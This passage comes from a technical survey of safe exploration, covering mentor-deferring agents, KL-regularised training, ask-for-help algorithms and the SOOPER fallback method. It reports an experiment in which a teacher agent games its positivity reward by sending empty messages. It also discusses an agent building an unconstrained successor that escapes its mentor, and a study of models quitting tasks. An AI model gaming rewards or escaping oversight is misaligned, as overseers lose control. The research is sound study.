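Suppose the agent gives some probability to a negative reward on the next step. The reward turns out not to be negative, and the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that these probabilities, added up over the agent's whole life, come to at most ln(1/w) on average. For rewards s steps ahead, the limit is s times as large. V can fall to −1 only if the agent's probability of negative rewards, averaged over the discounted future, is at least 1/L. The expected number of steps on which a mentor takes over for safety is therefore at most

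L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

With an L of 2^20, a γ of 0.99 and a w of 2^(−100), this is about 1.05 million × 100 × 69.3, or 7.3 billion steps. At one decision per second, that would be 230 years of a mentor's time. The bound doesn't grow with the length of the run, so these deferrals eventually become a negligible share of the steps, but that could take longer than a mentor's lifetime.

The bound depends far more on the complexity of the event than on the complexity of the world. If the program for the true world takes a million bits instead of a hundred, the bound rises ten-thousandfold. But each additional bit of K(E) doubles both the L that the guarantee requires and the bound, so covering an event of 40 bits instead of 20 multiplies the bound by about a million. In the example above, the 20 bits must also cover C, which includes the instructions for joining two programs, so there may be none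 left for E. Even a hundred-character program takes 800 bits at eight bits per character.

The true number of deferrals may be much lower than the bound, but it must also rise steeply with K(E). Ebtekar and Cohen's result extends to events that have happened before. The agent can cause E for the nth time by itself only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C).

One such event is the agent taking any action. Suppose this takes 5 bits to describe. If L is just large enough to cover a 20-bit event, the agent has to leave roughly its first 430 steps to mentors. For a 40-bit event, that rises to roughly 50 million.

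The formula also means that one demonstration by a mentor may not be enough. If an event takes ten fewer bits than the most complicated event that L covers, it must happen 37 times before the agent can cause it by itself. A robot whose L covers complicated accidents might therefore have to watch its owners clear dozens of attics before it could clear one itself.

### What the handcuffs leave open

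No one can run this agent, because its prior isn't computable and no program can always tell whether V has fallen to −1. Restricting the prior to worlds that a program can simulate quickly, as Cohen and Hutter did in 2020, would still leave a very slow algorithm. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the agent, since some recent work suggests that such networks are biased towards simple explanations, much as the universal prior is. They report no experiments, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether any setting of L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

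Like the 2020 agent, this one can't tell good novelty from bad. It can't be the first to achieve something that is simple to describe but beyond every mentor's ability. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that they are safe. The theorem doesn't prevent novelty that takes many bits to describe, whether it is a cure or a catastrophe. A complicated catastrophe may need a simple first step that the theorem does prevent, but this isn't guaranteed.

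The mentors must never cause the events that the designer fears, even in situations that the agent has left them in. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible this is. A mentor only needs to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. But the agent turns to its mentors for safety in the least familiar situations, when a person is also most likely not to know what to do.

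Finally, the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took over the original agent could then be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor is a new event, so a large enough L would prevent it, but only if a short program can recognise a successor. A robot that writes and runs software every day might build one without doing anything that looks new.

### Staying close to a person

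A more common way to keep an agent on familiar ground is to penalise it for departing from what a person would do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues describe all the leading language models of the time as products of this method. Developers first train a model to predict what people write. They then train it further to earn reward, while penalising its KL divergence from the original predictor. KL divergence measures how much evidence the agent's actions provide, on average, that they came from the agent and not the predictor. If the agent always takes an action to which the predictor gives a probability of 1%, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

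If the developers could measure the agent's divergence from the person herself, the method would reliably rule out anything she never does, because an agent that might take an action she has zero probability of taking has infinite divergence. But the developers have only an imitation of her. Training makes the imitator give high probabilities to what she does, though it can still give small probabilities to things she would never do. Even an excellent imitator may give a forbidden action a probability of 1%, and an agent can then take that action with a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator.

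For an ideal Bayesian imitator with a universal prior, the problem arises whenever something simple happens for the first time. Any model of the person has a variant that agrees with it until some simple event E happens, then does whatever earns the agent nearly the maximum reward. The variant's program is longer by only Δ bits, which describe E, the reward and the search for a good policy, including one number that the search needs. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. The imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the person becoming a reward maximiser when E happens. However safely the person has always behaved, an agent that becomes a reward maximiser at E diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits over its whole life.

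This is the same construction as in the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs, except that the person, rather than the world, changes at the novel moment. The possibility that the person may change leaves the agent free to do as it likes, whereas a possible change in the world gives it a reason to stop.

More data on the person's behaviour hardly helps, because the agent only has to wait for an event that has yet to happen. As the record grows, the simplest such event becomes more complicated, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Constraining the agent with total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under that constraint raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even when the developers compare it with the person herself.

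They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent's reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They capped the agent's divergence from the unmodified model at 10 or 20 nats over a whole chat of 256 tokens (word fragments).

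With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the budget, but each later one added almost nothing to the divergence, because by then the unmodified model also gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. In longer chats with the same 20-nat budget, a larger share of the teacher's messages was empty, so a low divergence per token offers little protection.

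With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the unmodified model gives a 1 in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, switch an imitator to a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow. The theorem also relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, and the experiment doesn't show this, since silence is simple anyway. The experiment covered a single task, and the team discarded one of seven training runs because that agent had learned to earn too little reward. Cohen and colleagues also say in the published abstract that current systems were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it.

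Their remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help when plausible models of the person disagree. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), this imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks the person with the remaining 0.3. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the person.

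In a simulated example, the cautious imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million models of the woman who normally chose for them. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a choice. The imitator asked her an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

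Commenters on a forum post about the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. In one example, a person might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if its steps made no sense as things a person would do. The paper claims only that its agent avoids catastrophe and does somewhat better than people.

Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their remedy on a language model because no one knows a practical way to compute the cautious imitator. Several neural networks trained side by side might stand in for the set of plausible models. But the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every important way the person might behave.

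## Asking for help without a prior over worlds

The agent designed by Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and their co-authors has no hypotheses about the world, so they do not have to cover every way the world might work. Before turning to its mentor, the agent checks a record of what the mentor did in similar situations, rather than checking hypotheses as the Bayesian agents do. In place of a prior, the approach assumes that what the mentor teaches in one state carries over to similar states, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn.

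### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues introduced the approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. On each of T steps, the agent sees an input, which describes its situation, and either acts or asks the mentor to show it what to do. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1. This is the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

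Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, aₜ).

Here xₜ is the input at step t, m(xₜ) is what the mentor would do there, and aₜ is what the agent does.

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe, and the agent takes a 1% risk on 500 of a million steps. Adding up the payoffs gives the agent a score of 999,995 out of 1,000,000, but multiplying them gives its chance of survival, which is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

Adding up the risks on each step is harmless, but dividing the sum by T hides the danger. The chance of a catastrophe is never more than the sum, so if the sum goes to zero, the chance of a catastrophe does too. The paper proves the same bound for both.

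The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so the approach also suits the robot in front of the attic, which may never see whether its owners are pleased.

### What carries over to similar states

The paper calls its first assumption local generalisation. If the mentor took an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation should be nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. Formally, there is a number L such that for any two inputs x and x′,

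|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If L is 1, copying the action the mentor took at an input 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point of risk. The agent doesn't need to know L. The inputs are points in n-dimensional space and can encode anything about the situation, not just the agent's location.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. The paper proves that if the mentor's policy can be any policy that satisfies it, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

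The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without breaking the assumption. An answer about one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others.

For example, suppose an agent takes a million steps, divided equally into 10,000 sections, with L equal to 1, and asks for help only 1,000 times. It gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds an average risk of 0.000025, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. Knowing L and every future input in advance wouldn't improve that chance.

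### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The second assumption limits how complex the mentor's policy can be. Learning theory has two standard measures of complexity for classes of policies that choose between two actions. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner, if the learner is told the right answer after each guess and some policy in the class fits all the answers.

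Suppose the mentor carries any box below some weight limit and leaves the rest, and the robot doesn't know the limit. The class contains one policy for each possible limit. Its VC dimension is 1, because the mentor might carry or leave any single box, but no limit makes them carry the heavier of two boxes and leave the lighter. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep presenting a box whose weight is halfway between the heaviest known to be carried and the lightest known to be left, and then declare the robot's guess wrong. If boxes came in only 1,000 different weights, the adversary could force at most nine mistakes.

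The adversary must choose weights with unlimited precision, which rarely happens in practice. Plaut and colleagues therefore also consider smooth inputs, where the adversary picks only the distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution can be at most 1/σ times as concentrated as the uniform one. After 20 halvings, the remaining gap is about a millionth of the range, so a smooth input falls into it with probability at most about 1/σ times one in a million.

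The positive theorem holds if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. For the class in the impossibility proof, both dimensions are infinite, because each new section adds one to the VC dimension. It remains open whether finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary picks the exact inputs.

### When the agent asks

The agent must know the class, though not which of its policies the mentor follows. It starts with equal weights on a finite list of policies that approximates the class. At each step it does the following.

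1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a policy from the list, usually by drawing one according to the weights, and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
3. It searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took *that same action*. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
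4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the record limits the harm when it does. For example, if we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs and a million steps asks at random on a tenth of the steps and treats situations within 0.0001 of each other as similar. It departs from the mentor about 100 times, and each departure adds a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, for a total of at most about 0.01 × L.

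For a class of dimension n, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a query also goes to zero. Both bounds are larger for classes of higher dimension.

The equal weights resemble a prior over mentor policies, like Mentee's. The algorithm still assumes a form of realizability, since the mentor's true policy must be in the class, but this assumption concerns only what the mentor does, not how the world works. The list of policies can also be too long to go through in practice. In the example above, the paper's general bound for a class of VC dimension 5 allows about 10^28 entries, and the algorithm must go through the list repeatedly.

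### Staying or leaving once more

On its first step, the agent that can stay or leave has an empty record, so it asks. If the world is good, a mentor who knows this leaves, and the agent does the same. If the world is bad, the mentor stays, and the agent records "stay" for that situation. From then on, the agent stays without asking whenever it draws a policy that stays. When it draws one that leaves, it asks again, because its record has no case of the mentor leaving in that situation. The agent never leaves unless its mentor would, and its regret is zero in both worlds, apart from any penalty for asking.

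Kosoy's agent reaches the same result by ruling out a false hypothesis about the world. The agent without a prior over worlds doesn't know that leaving could be fatal, or even that there are two possible worlds. That makes it safe against dangers nobody has thought of, but it also limits what it can learn. If its mentor stays because it doesn't know that leaving is better, the agent will stay forever too, even in the good world. Kosoy's agent could learn that leaving is better from a single lucky step by a mediocre advisor.

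### From surviving to earning reward

The first paper compares the mentor and the agent on the inputs the agent meets. Its measure of regret therefore leaves out any loss from getting into a worse position, unless that counts as a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues removed this limitation in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, where the agent's actions determine its next state and it has to earn reward as well as survive. The world can have infinitely many states and contain traps, and nobody resets the agent.

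Let s₁, s₂, … be the states that the agent passes through, and z₁, z₂, … the states that the mentor would have passed through from the same start. Regret is

E[ Σ r(zₜ, m(zₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where r is the reward for taking an action in a state. This is regret from the start, with the mentor as the reference policy.

The proof starts from an ordinary learning algorithm and turns it into a safe agent by three reductions.

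- **Fewer answers.** The ordinary algorithm hears the mentor's action after every step. In a class of Littlestone dimension d, it makes at most d mistakes. The first reduction lets it hear the answer only with probability k/T on each step, which raises the bound on mistakes to d × T/k.
- **Cheaper mistakes.** The second reduction adds the record, and makes the agent ask when no similar case supports its proposed action. If "similar" means within a distance ε, the total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's is at most L × ε times the number of mistakes.
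- **From safety to reward.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function at once. The proof can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving from one state to another. It follows that the agent's chances of being in any given set of states stay close to the mentor's. As no step pays more than 1, the agent loses at most about T times the bound on its risk.

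The last step requires local generalisation for the world's transitions, meaning that repeating the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states.

With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the theorem states that regret is at most of the order of

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

where the 1/σ drops out in the Littlestone case. The number of queries grows at the same power of T. Suppose n, d and L are all 1, and the agent runs for a hundred million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks about a million times and makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total of 0.01, so the agent loses at most about 0.01 per step on average.

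Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for worlds with infinitely many states in which an agent can recover from every error. So with a mentor, allowing traps doesn't worsen the guaranteed rate. To its authors' knowledge, the paper's theorem is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for worlds with both traps and infinitely many states. The earlier guarantees with a mentor, including Kosoy's, covered only worlds with finitely many states, which an agent could in principle ask about one by one.

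### How self-sufficient the agent becomes

The paper also claims that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, because the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero as T grows. But T is the planned length of the run, so this result means that an agent planned for a longer run asks less often. Within a single run, the agent asks at random with the same probability on every step, however much experience it has gained.

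The example of staying or leaving shows how wasteful this can be. Suppose the world is bad, the agent runs for 10,000 steps, and its list contains only two policies, one that stays and one that leaves. With the paper's settings for n = 1, the agent asks for help about ten times because it has drawn the policy that leaves, and about 1,000 times at random, even though the mentor's first answer had already shown whether to stay or leave.

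Plaut and colleagues say that a standard trick removes the need to know T. The agent works in stages, each twice as long as the one before, and asks for help at a lower rate in each stage. This makes a single agent more independent over time. But its total chance of catastrophe includes the risks it took in early stages, so that total can't go to zero as the run continues. The designer would have to make even the first stage long enough to keep the total small.

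The number of dimensions, n, matters more. The random questions alone take up a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of the T steps. For this to fall to a tenth, T has to be 10^4 in one dimension, 10^12 in five and 10^22 in ten. At ten decisions per second, 10^12 steps take over 3,000 years. These figures come from the algorithm itself, so they hold even if the bound is loose. Other settings would reduce the random questions but lead the agent to make more mistakes. The paper acknowledges that its rates are only barely sublinear when n is large, and suggests starting the agent with recorded demonstrations.

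An agent that keeps entering unfamiliar states also keeps asking for help, because the bound on its queries grows with the spread of the states it has met. This is good for safety, but it means the agent is guaranteed to become independent only if it eventually meets unfamiliar situations less often.

### When similar states differ in danger

Suppose the household robot has watched its owner walk across one attic beam, and the next beam looks the same but is rotten. If the robot's description of a beam leaves out the rot, the distance between the two states is zero, and the record supports walking across both. Then no value of L satisfies the assumption, so neither theorem applies.

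Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that records only size would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together, and a better encoding would place them further apart. The designers therefore need an encoding that reflects differences in danger they may not know about. Extra features also add dimensions, and each dimension makes the agent ask for help more.

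The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, which could come from an out-of-distribution detector, a tool that flags inputs unlike its training data. But the theorem requires these distances to be exact, and the paper calls reliable detection a major open problem. Some assumption about similarity is unavoidable, because if any departure from the mentor could be fatal, however similar the situation, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The first paper proves that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and finite VC dimension.

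Neither paper reports experiments in its main text, but members of the group have tested trained agents' ability to recognise that they need help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun, a video game in which agents tend to learn a wrong goal that happens to match the right one during training. Asking for help always improved the agents' performance. But when the decision to ask was based on an agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Such an agent can't distinguish two scenes that differ only in where the coin is, as with the two beams.

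*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert. The tests used 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. In each, an agent mastered one set of tasks by itself and then faced different ones, where it could hand control to a simulated expert but incurred a penalty for doing so. No method performed best in more than three environments. In 10 of the 19, a detector that measures how far a state lies from familiar ones did significantly worse than simple measures of the agent's confidence. Handing over at random, with a suitably chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

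This result is discouraging for a theory that relies on recognising unfamiliar states, but it doesn't refute it. The experiment tested only one detector of unfamiliar states, which checked whether a state was new, not whether the expert had taken the proposed action in a similar state. The score also averaged reward minus a penalty for asking for help, so a rare disaster could go unnoticed in it, as it could in a sum of payoffs. Random handovers may do well on average but give no protection at the particular moment when a mistake would be fatal.

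### When the mentor makes mistakes

Both theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee no more safety than the mentor has. A mentor who takes a one-in-a-million risk on each of a million steps has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. An agent with a regret of 0.01 would have at least a 36% chance, which would count as success under the theorem. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the application.

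An occasional mistake by the mentor is a different problem, because the theorems assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same state. A tired mentor who once crosses the rotten beam and gets lucky violates this assumption. The agent permanently records the crossing. The next time one of its policies proposes crossing a similar beam, the agent finds a precedent and goes ahead without asking.

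### Being cautious without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive for every deployed system. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with no mentor that can always either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy trained beforehand. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Committing is worthwhile for the most familiar input, which they place at the origin, and its reward changes at a rate of at most L as inputs move away from the origin.

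They prove that some caution is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. If every input lies at a distance T, the agent can't tell whether committing would earn 1 or lose about L × T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

The algorithm abstains whenever an input is further than ln T from the origin, where T is the number of steps. Inside this radius it learns by trial and error, as ordinary algorithms do. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm. With a million steps and an L of 1, the radius is about 14, and a single trial can lose about that much.

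For any fixed distribution of independent inputs, regret is sublinear. It grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus the number of inputs expected outside the radius, with additional logarithmic factors. With these included, and ignoring constants, the bound in one dimension is worse than that of an agent that always abstains, unless T is at least about 25 million.

The agent must also be able to make up later for any losses inside the region. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, because a long enough run makes up for any finite loss. A longer run can't make up for leaving in the bad world, because that loss grows with the length of the run.

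In practice, a language-model agent can abstain by quitting its task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, which Plaut co-wrote, tested this option with 12 models on 144 risky and underspecified tasks, rating safety from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. Telling them that they *must* quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40.

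The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stricter instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Every task gave the agent a reason to be careful, so the study can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. The study also doesn't test the theory, because these agents judged for themselves whether a situation was too risky, without a record of a mentor's actions or a measure of similarity.

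## A known safe policy as the fallback in continuous control

Quitting a task keeps an agent safe only if stopping is safe. A race car at full speed needs a fallback that keeps driving it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that uses such a fallback, and tests it on simulated robots and a real remote-controlled car.

The "prior" in the paper's title is a cautious policy, not a set of weights over hypotheses. The developers obtain this policy beforehand, in a simulator or from recorded data, and it serves as the fallback.

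### Separating reward from cost

SOOPER works in a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The constrained version adds a cost function c and a budget d. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where r is the reward function and γ the discount factor. A race car might earn reward for approaching its goal and incur costs for hitting obstacles.

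The budget limits the average cost per run, so if a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy may crash in one run out of a hundred. In safe exploration, the agent has to stay within the budget throughout learning as well as afterward.

SOOPER learns in episodes and resets after each one, so in theory no trap lasts beyond an episode. But if a real car is damaged, someone has to repair it before the next run. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

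### Growing a safe set

SOOPER builds on a decade of work with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior in the usual sense of weights over hypotheses, which here are smooth functions. Given data, it estimates the function at every point, with error bars that are narrower near the data.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used this to choose settings safely, for example for electrical stimulation of patients with spinal cord injuries. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, must never try a setting whose result falls below a threshold h. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe. From a safe setting x, it certifies another setting x′ if

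l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here l(x) is the lower end of the error bar at x, and L is the fastest rate at which the result can change. If l(x) is 0.8, h is 0.5 and L is 1, every setting within 0.3 of x is safe to try. SafeOpt then tests the setting with the widest error bar among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. The smoothness assumption resembles the local generalisation assumption of Plaut and colleagues, but SafeOpt must be given L.

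If dangerous settings separate the best setting from those known to be safe, SafeOpt may never certify the best one, so Sui and colleagues promise only the best result that can be reached safely. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the method to flying robots, starting from controller settings known to be safe. *GoSafe* (2021) points out that such applications searched over a controller's settings but ignored the robot's state.

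Later methods took states into account. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses SafeOpt's inequality to certify states that the agent may enter. Several methods for learning whole policies begin with a phase in which the agent ignores reward and only enlarges its safe set. They can guarantee a good policy at the end, but the agent may perform arbitrarily badly until then. SOOPER was designed to guarantee performance during learning as well.

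### When the fallback takes over

Each episode of SOOPER has four steps.

1. The agent updates a probabilistic model of how the world responds to its actions. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty σ.
2. It trains an exploring policy inside this model, with a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.
3. It runs the exploring policy in the real world, but checks every action before taking it.
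4. It adds what it has observed to its data.

The check in step 3 adds the cost the agent has incurred so far to Q, a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take the proposed action and then follow the fallback for good. The agent takes the action if

cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d.

Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action. Finding the worst plausible model would be intractable, so the agent uses its best model and adds a penalty proportional to σ to Q for each predicted step.

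Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and discounting is negligible. The model predicts that the proposed action and the fallback together will use another 3, and the penalty for uncertainty is 2. The total is 11, so the fallback takes over. If more data later reduces the penalty to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the agent can take the action. The agent can therefore enter places that the fallback would avoid, provided the fallback could get it out within the budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) similarly uses a backup policy only when a model predicts a violation.

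### Learning to need the fallback less

The real run continues after the fallback takes over, but in the model the run ends there and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from that point.

Suppose the car can drive close to a tyre, earning 3 before the fallback takes over and earns another 4, for a total of 7. A wider route earns 9 without needing the fallback, so the agent learns to take it. If every route that avoided the fallback earned less than 7, the agent would learn to drive close to the tyre and let the fallback take over. Because the endings already account for the budget, standard reinforcement learning methods can train the policy without a separate constraint.

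When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the agent got no feedback about triggering the fallback, and its costs stayed high on both tasks they examined. With the endings, it used the fallback less as training went on.

The bonus for uncertainty helps the agent find better behaviour among the policies that already pass the check, and leads it to collect data that will let more policies pass. This data may come from places where the agent expects little reward. Uncertainty therefore makes an action more attractive when the agent plans, but less likely to pass the check when it acts.

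### What the theorems promise

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Regret compares the agent with the best policy that meets the constraint, added up over N episodes. It grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ is the most that about N log N observations could reveal about the dynamics. This is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which holds for very smooth dynamics, where Γ grows as a power of log N.

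Both theorems require several assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow the same normal distribution at every step.
- The dynamics, reward, cost and model uncertainty change at limited rates, and the designer knows these limits.
- The true dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, with a known bound on how irregular they can be. This takes the place of realizability.
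- The true dynamics always lie within the model's error bars, except with a small probability.
- The fallback meets the constraint under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its true future cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The penalty the theorem prescribes can be very large. With four state variables, a γ of 0.99, noise of 0.1 and the remaining constants equal to 1, it is about 3,000 times σ per step. With a budget of 10, an agent equally uncertain everywhere would leave every action to the fallback until σ fell below about 0.00003. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the SOOPER paper, describes such methods as often too conservative and in need of carefully tuned exploration bonuses. Its alternative requires a policy to meet the constraint in each of a finite number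 of sampled models.

The check also has a weakness when harm is rare and severe, because it counts costs that have occurred but not risks the agent took and survived. Suppose a crash costs 100, the budget is 1, and driving along a ledge carries a 0.9% risk of a crash at each step. The fallback can leave the ledge safely at any time. Each step has an expected cost of 0.9, so it passes the check, and if there is no crash, the next step passes too. After a hundred steps, the chance of a crash is about 60%, and the expected cost is about 60 times the budget. The published proof treats the state the agent actually reaches as no worse than the average it predicted. This doesn't matter if chance hardly affects later costs, but otherwise the safety theorem seems to need a further assumption.

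The proof of the regret bound assumes that if the agent is fairly certain what the fallback will do, it can't be much less certain about the best policy. But in the example of staying or leaving, if staying is the fallback, the check could block leaving forever. With smooth dynamics, a car can learn about a sharp turn by taking slightly gentler ones. If all the intermediate actions are dangerous, however, the agent faces the same gap as SafeOpt, and the stated assumptions don't seem to rule this out.

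### Simulated robots and a real car

The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and took σ from the disagreement between the networks' predictions. The agent also learned the reward and cost functions, which the main theorems assume are known. The results therefore test the design but not the theorems.

The main comparison covered five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, reaching a goal among hazards and driving a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback in a simulator whose physics differed from the test environment's, such as in the length of the pole or the strength of the motors. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier safe exploration method with a backup policy, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. All the methods started from the same cautious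 policy, and each had five training runs.

SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the constraint. The costs were averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

In another test, the agent saw the cart and pole only through three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. It stayed within the budget and came close to the best attainable reward. SOOPER also outperformed the other methods on a navigation task, using a fallback trained on two million recorded steps.

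The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward while the measured cost stayed within the budget. SOOPER also safely improved on a fallback trained on 25,000 steps recorded from the real car, about ten minutes of driving.

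Further tests suggest that the fallback's performance on the task matters as well as its safety. When the researchers halved the radius of the goal in the navigation task, SOOPER with a fallback policy trained on the larger goal learned faster than SAILR with a hand-written policy that only braked. Both met the constraint. Agents that learned the task from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes, including one that could fall back on the policy trained on the larger goal.

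On the cart-and-pole task, a larger penalty for uncertainty made SOOPER meet the constraint more reliably with little loss of reward. The exploration bonus needed more careful tuning, because regret rose when it was too small or too large.

### What the designers must get right

Wendl and colleagues argue that separating reward from cost prevents an agent from earning reward through harmful behaviour. This works only for harm that the cost function includes. Suppose the household robot gets its written reward for empty floor space, and its cost function counts only collisions. Carrying the boxes out of the attic causes no collisions, so every step passes the check, even if the owners wanted to keep the boxes.

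The method cannot represent doubt about whether the written reward is the intended one, and that doubt makes the robot in an assistance game defer. An extension of the theory lets the agent learn the reward function from observed rewards, but the agent plans for the highest plausible reward, whereas the cautious robot in Lavaland planned for the lowest.

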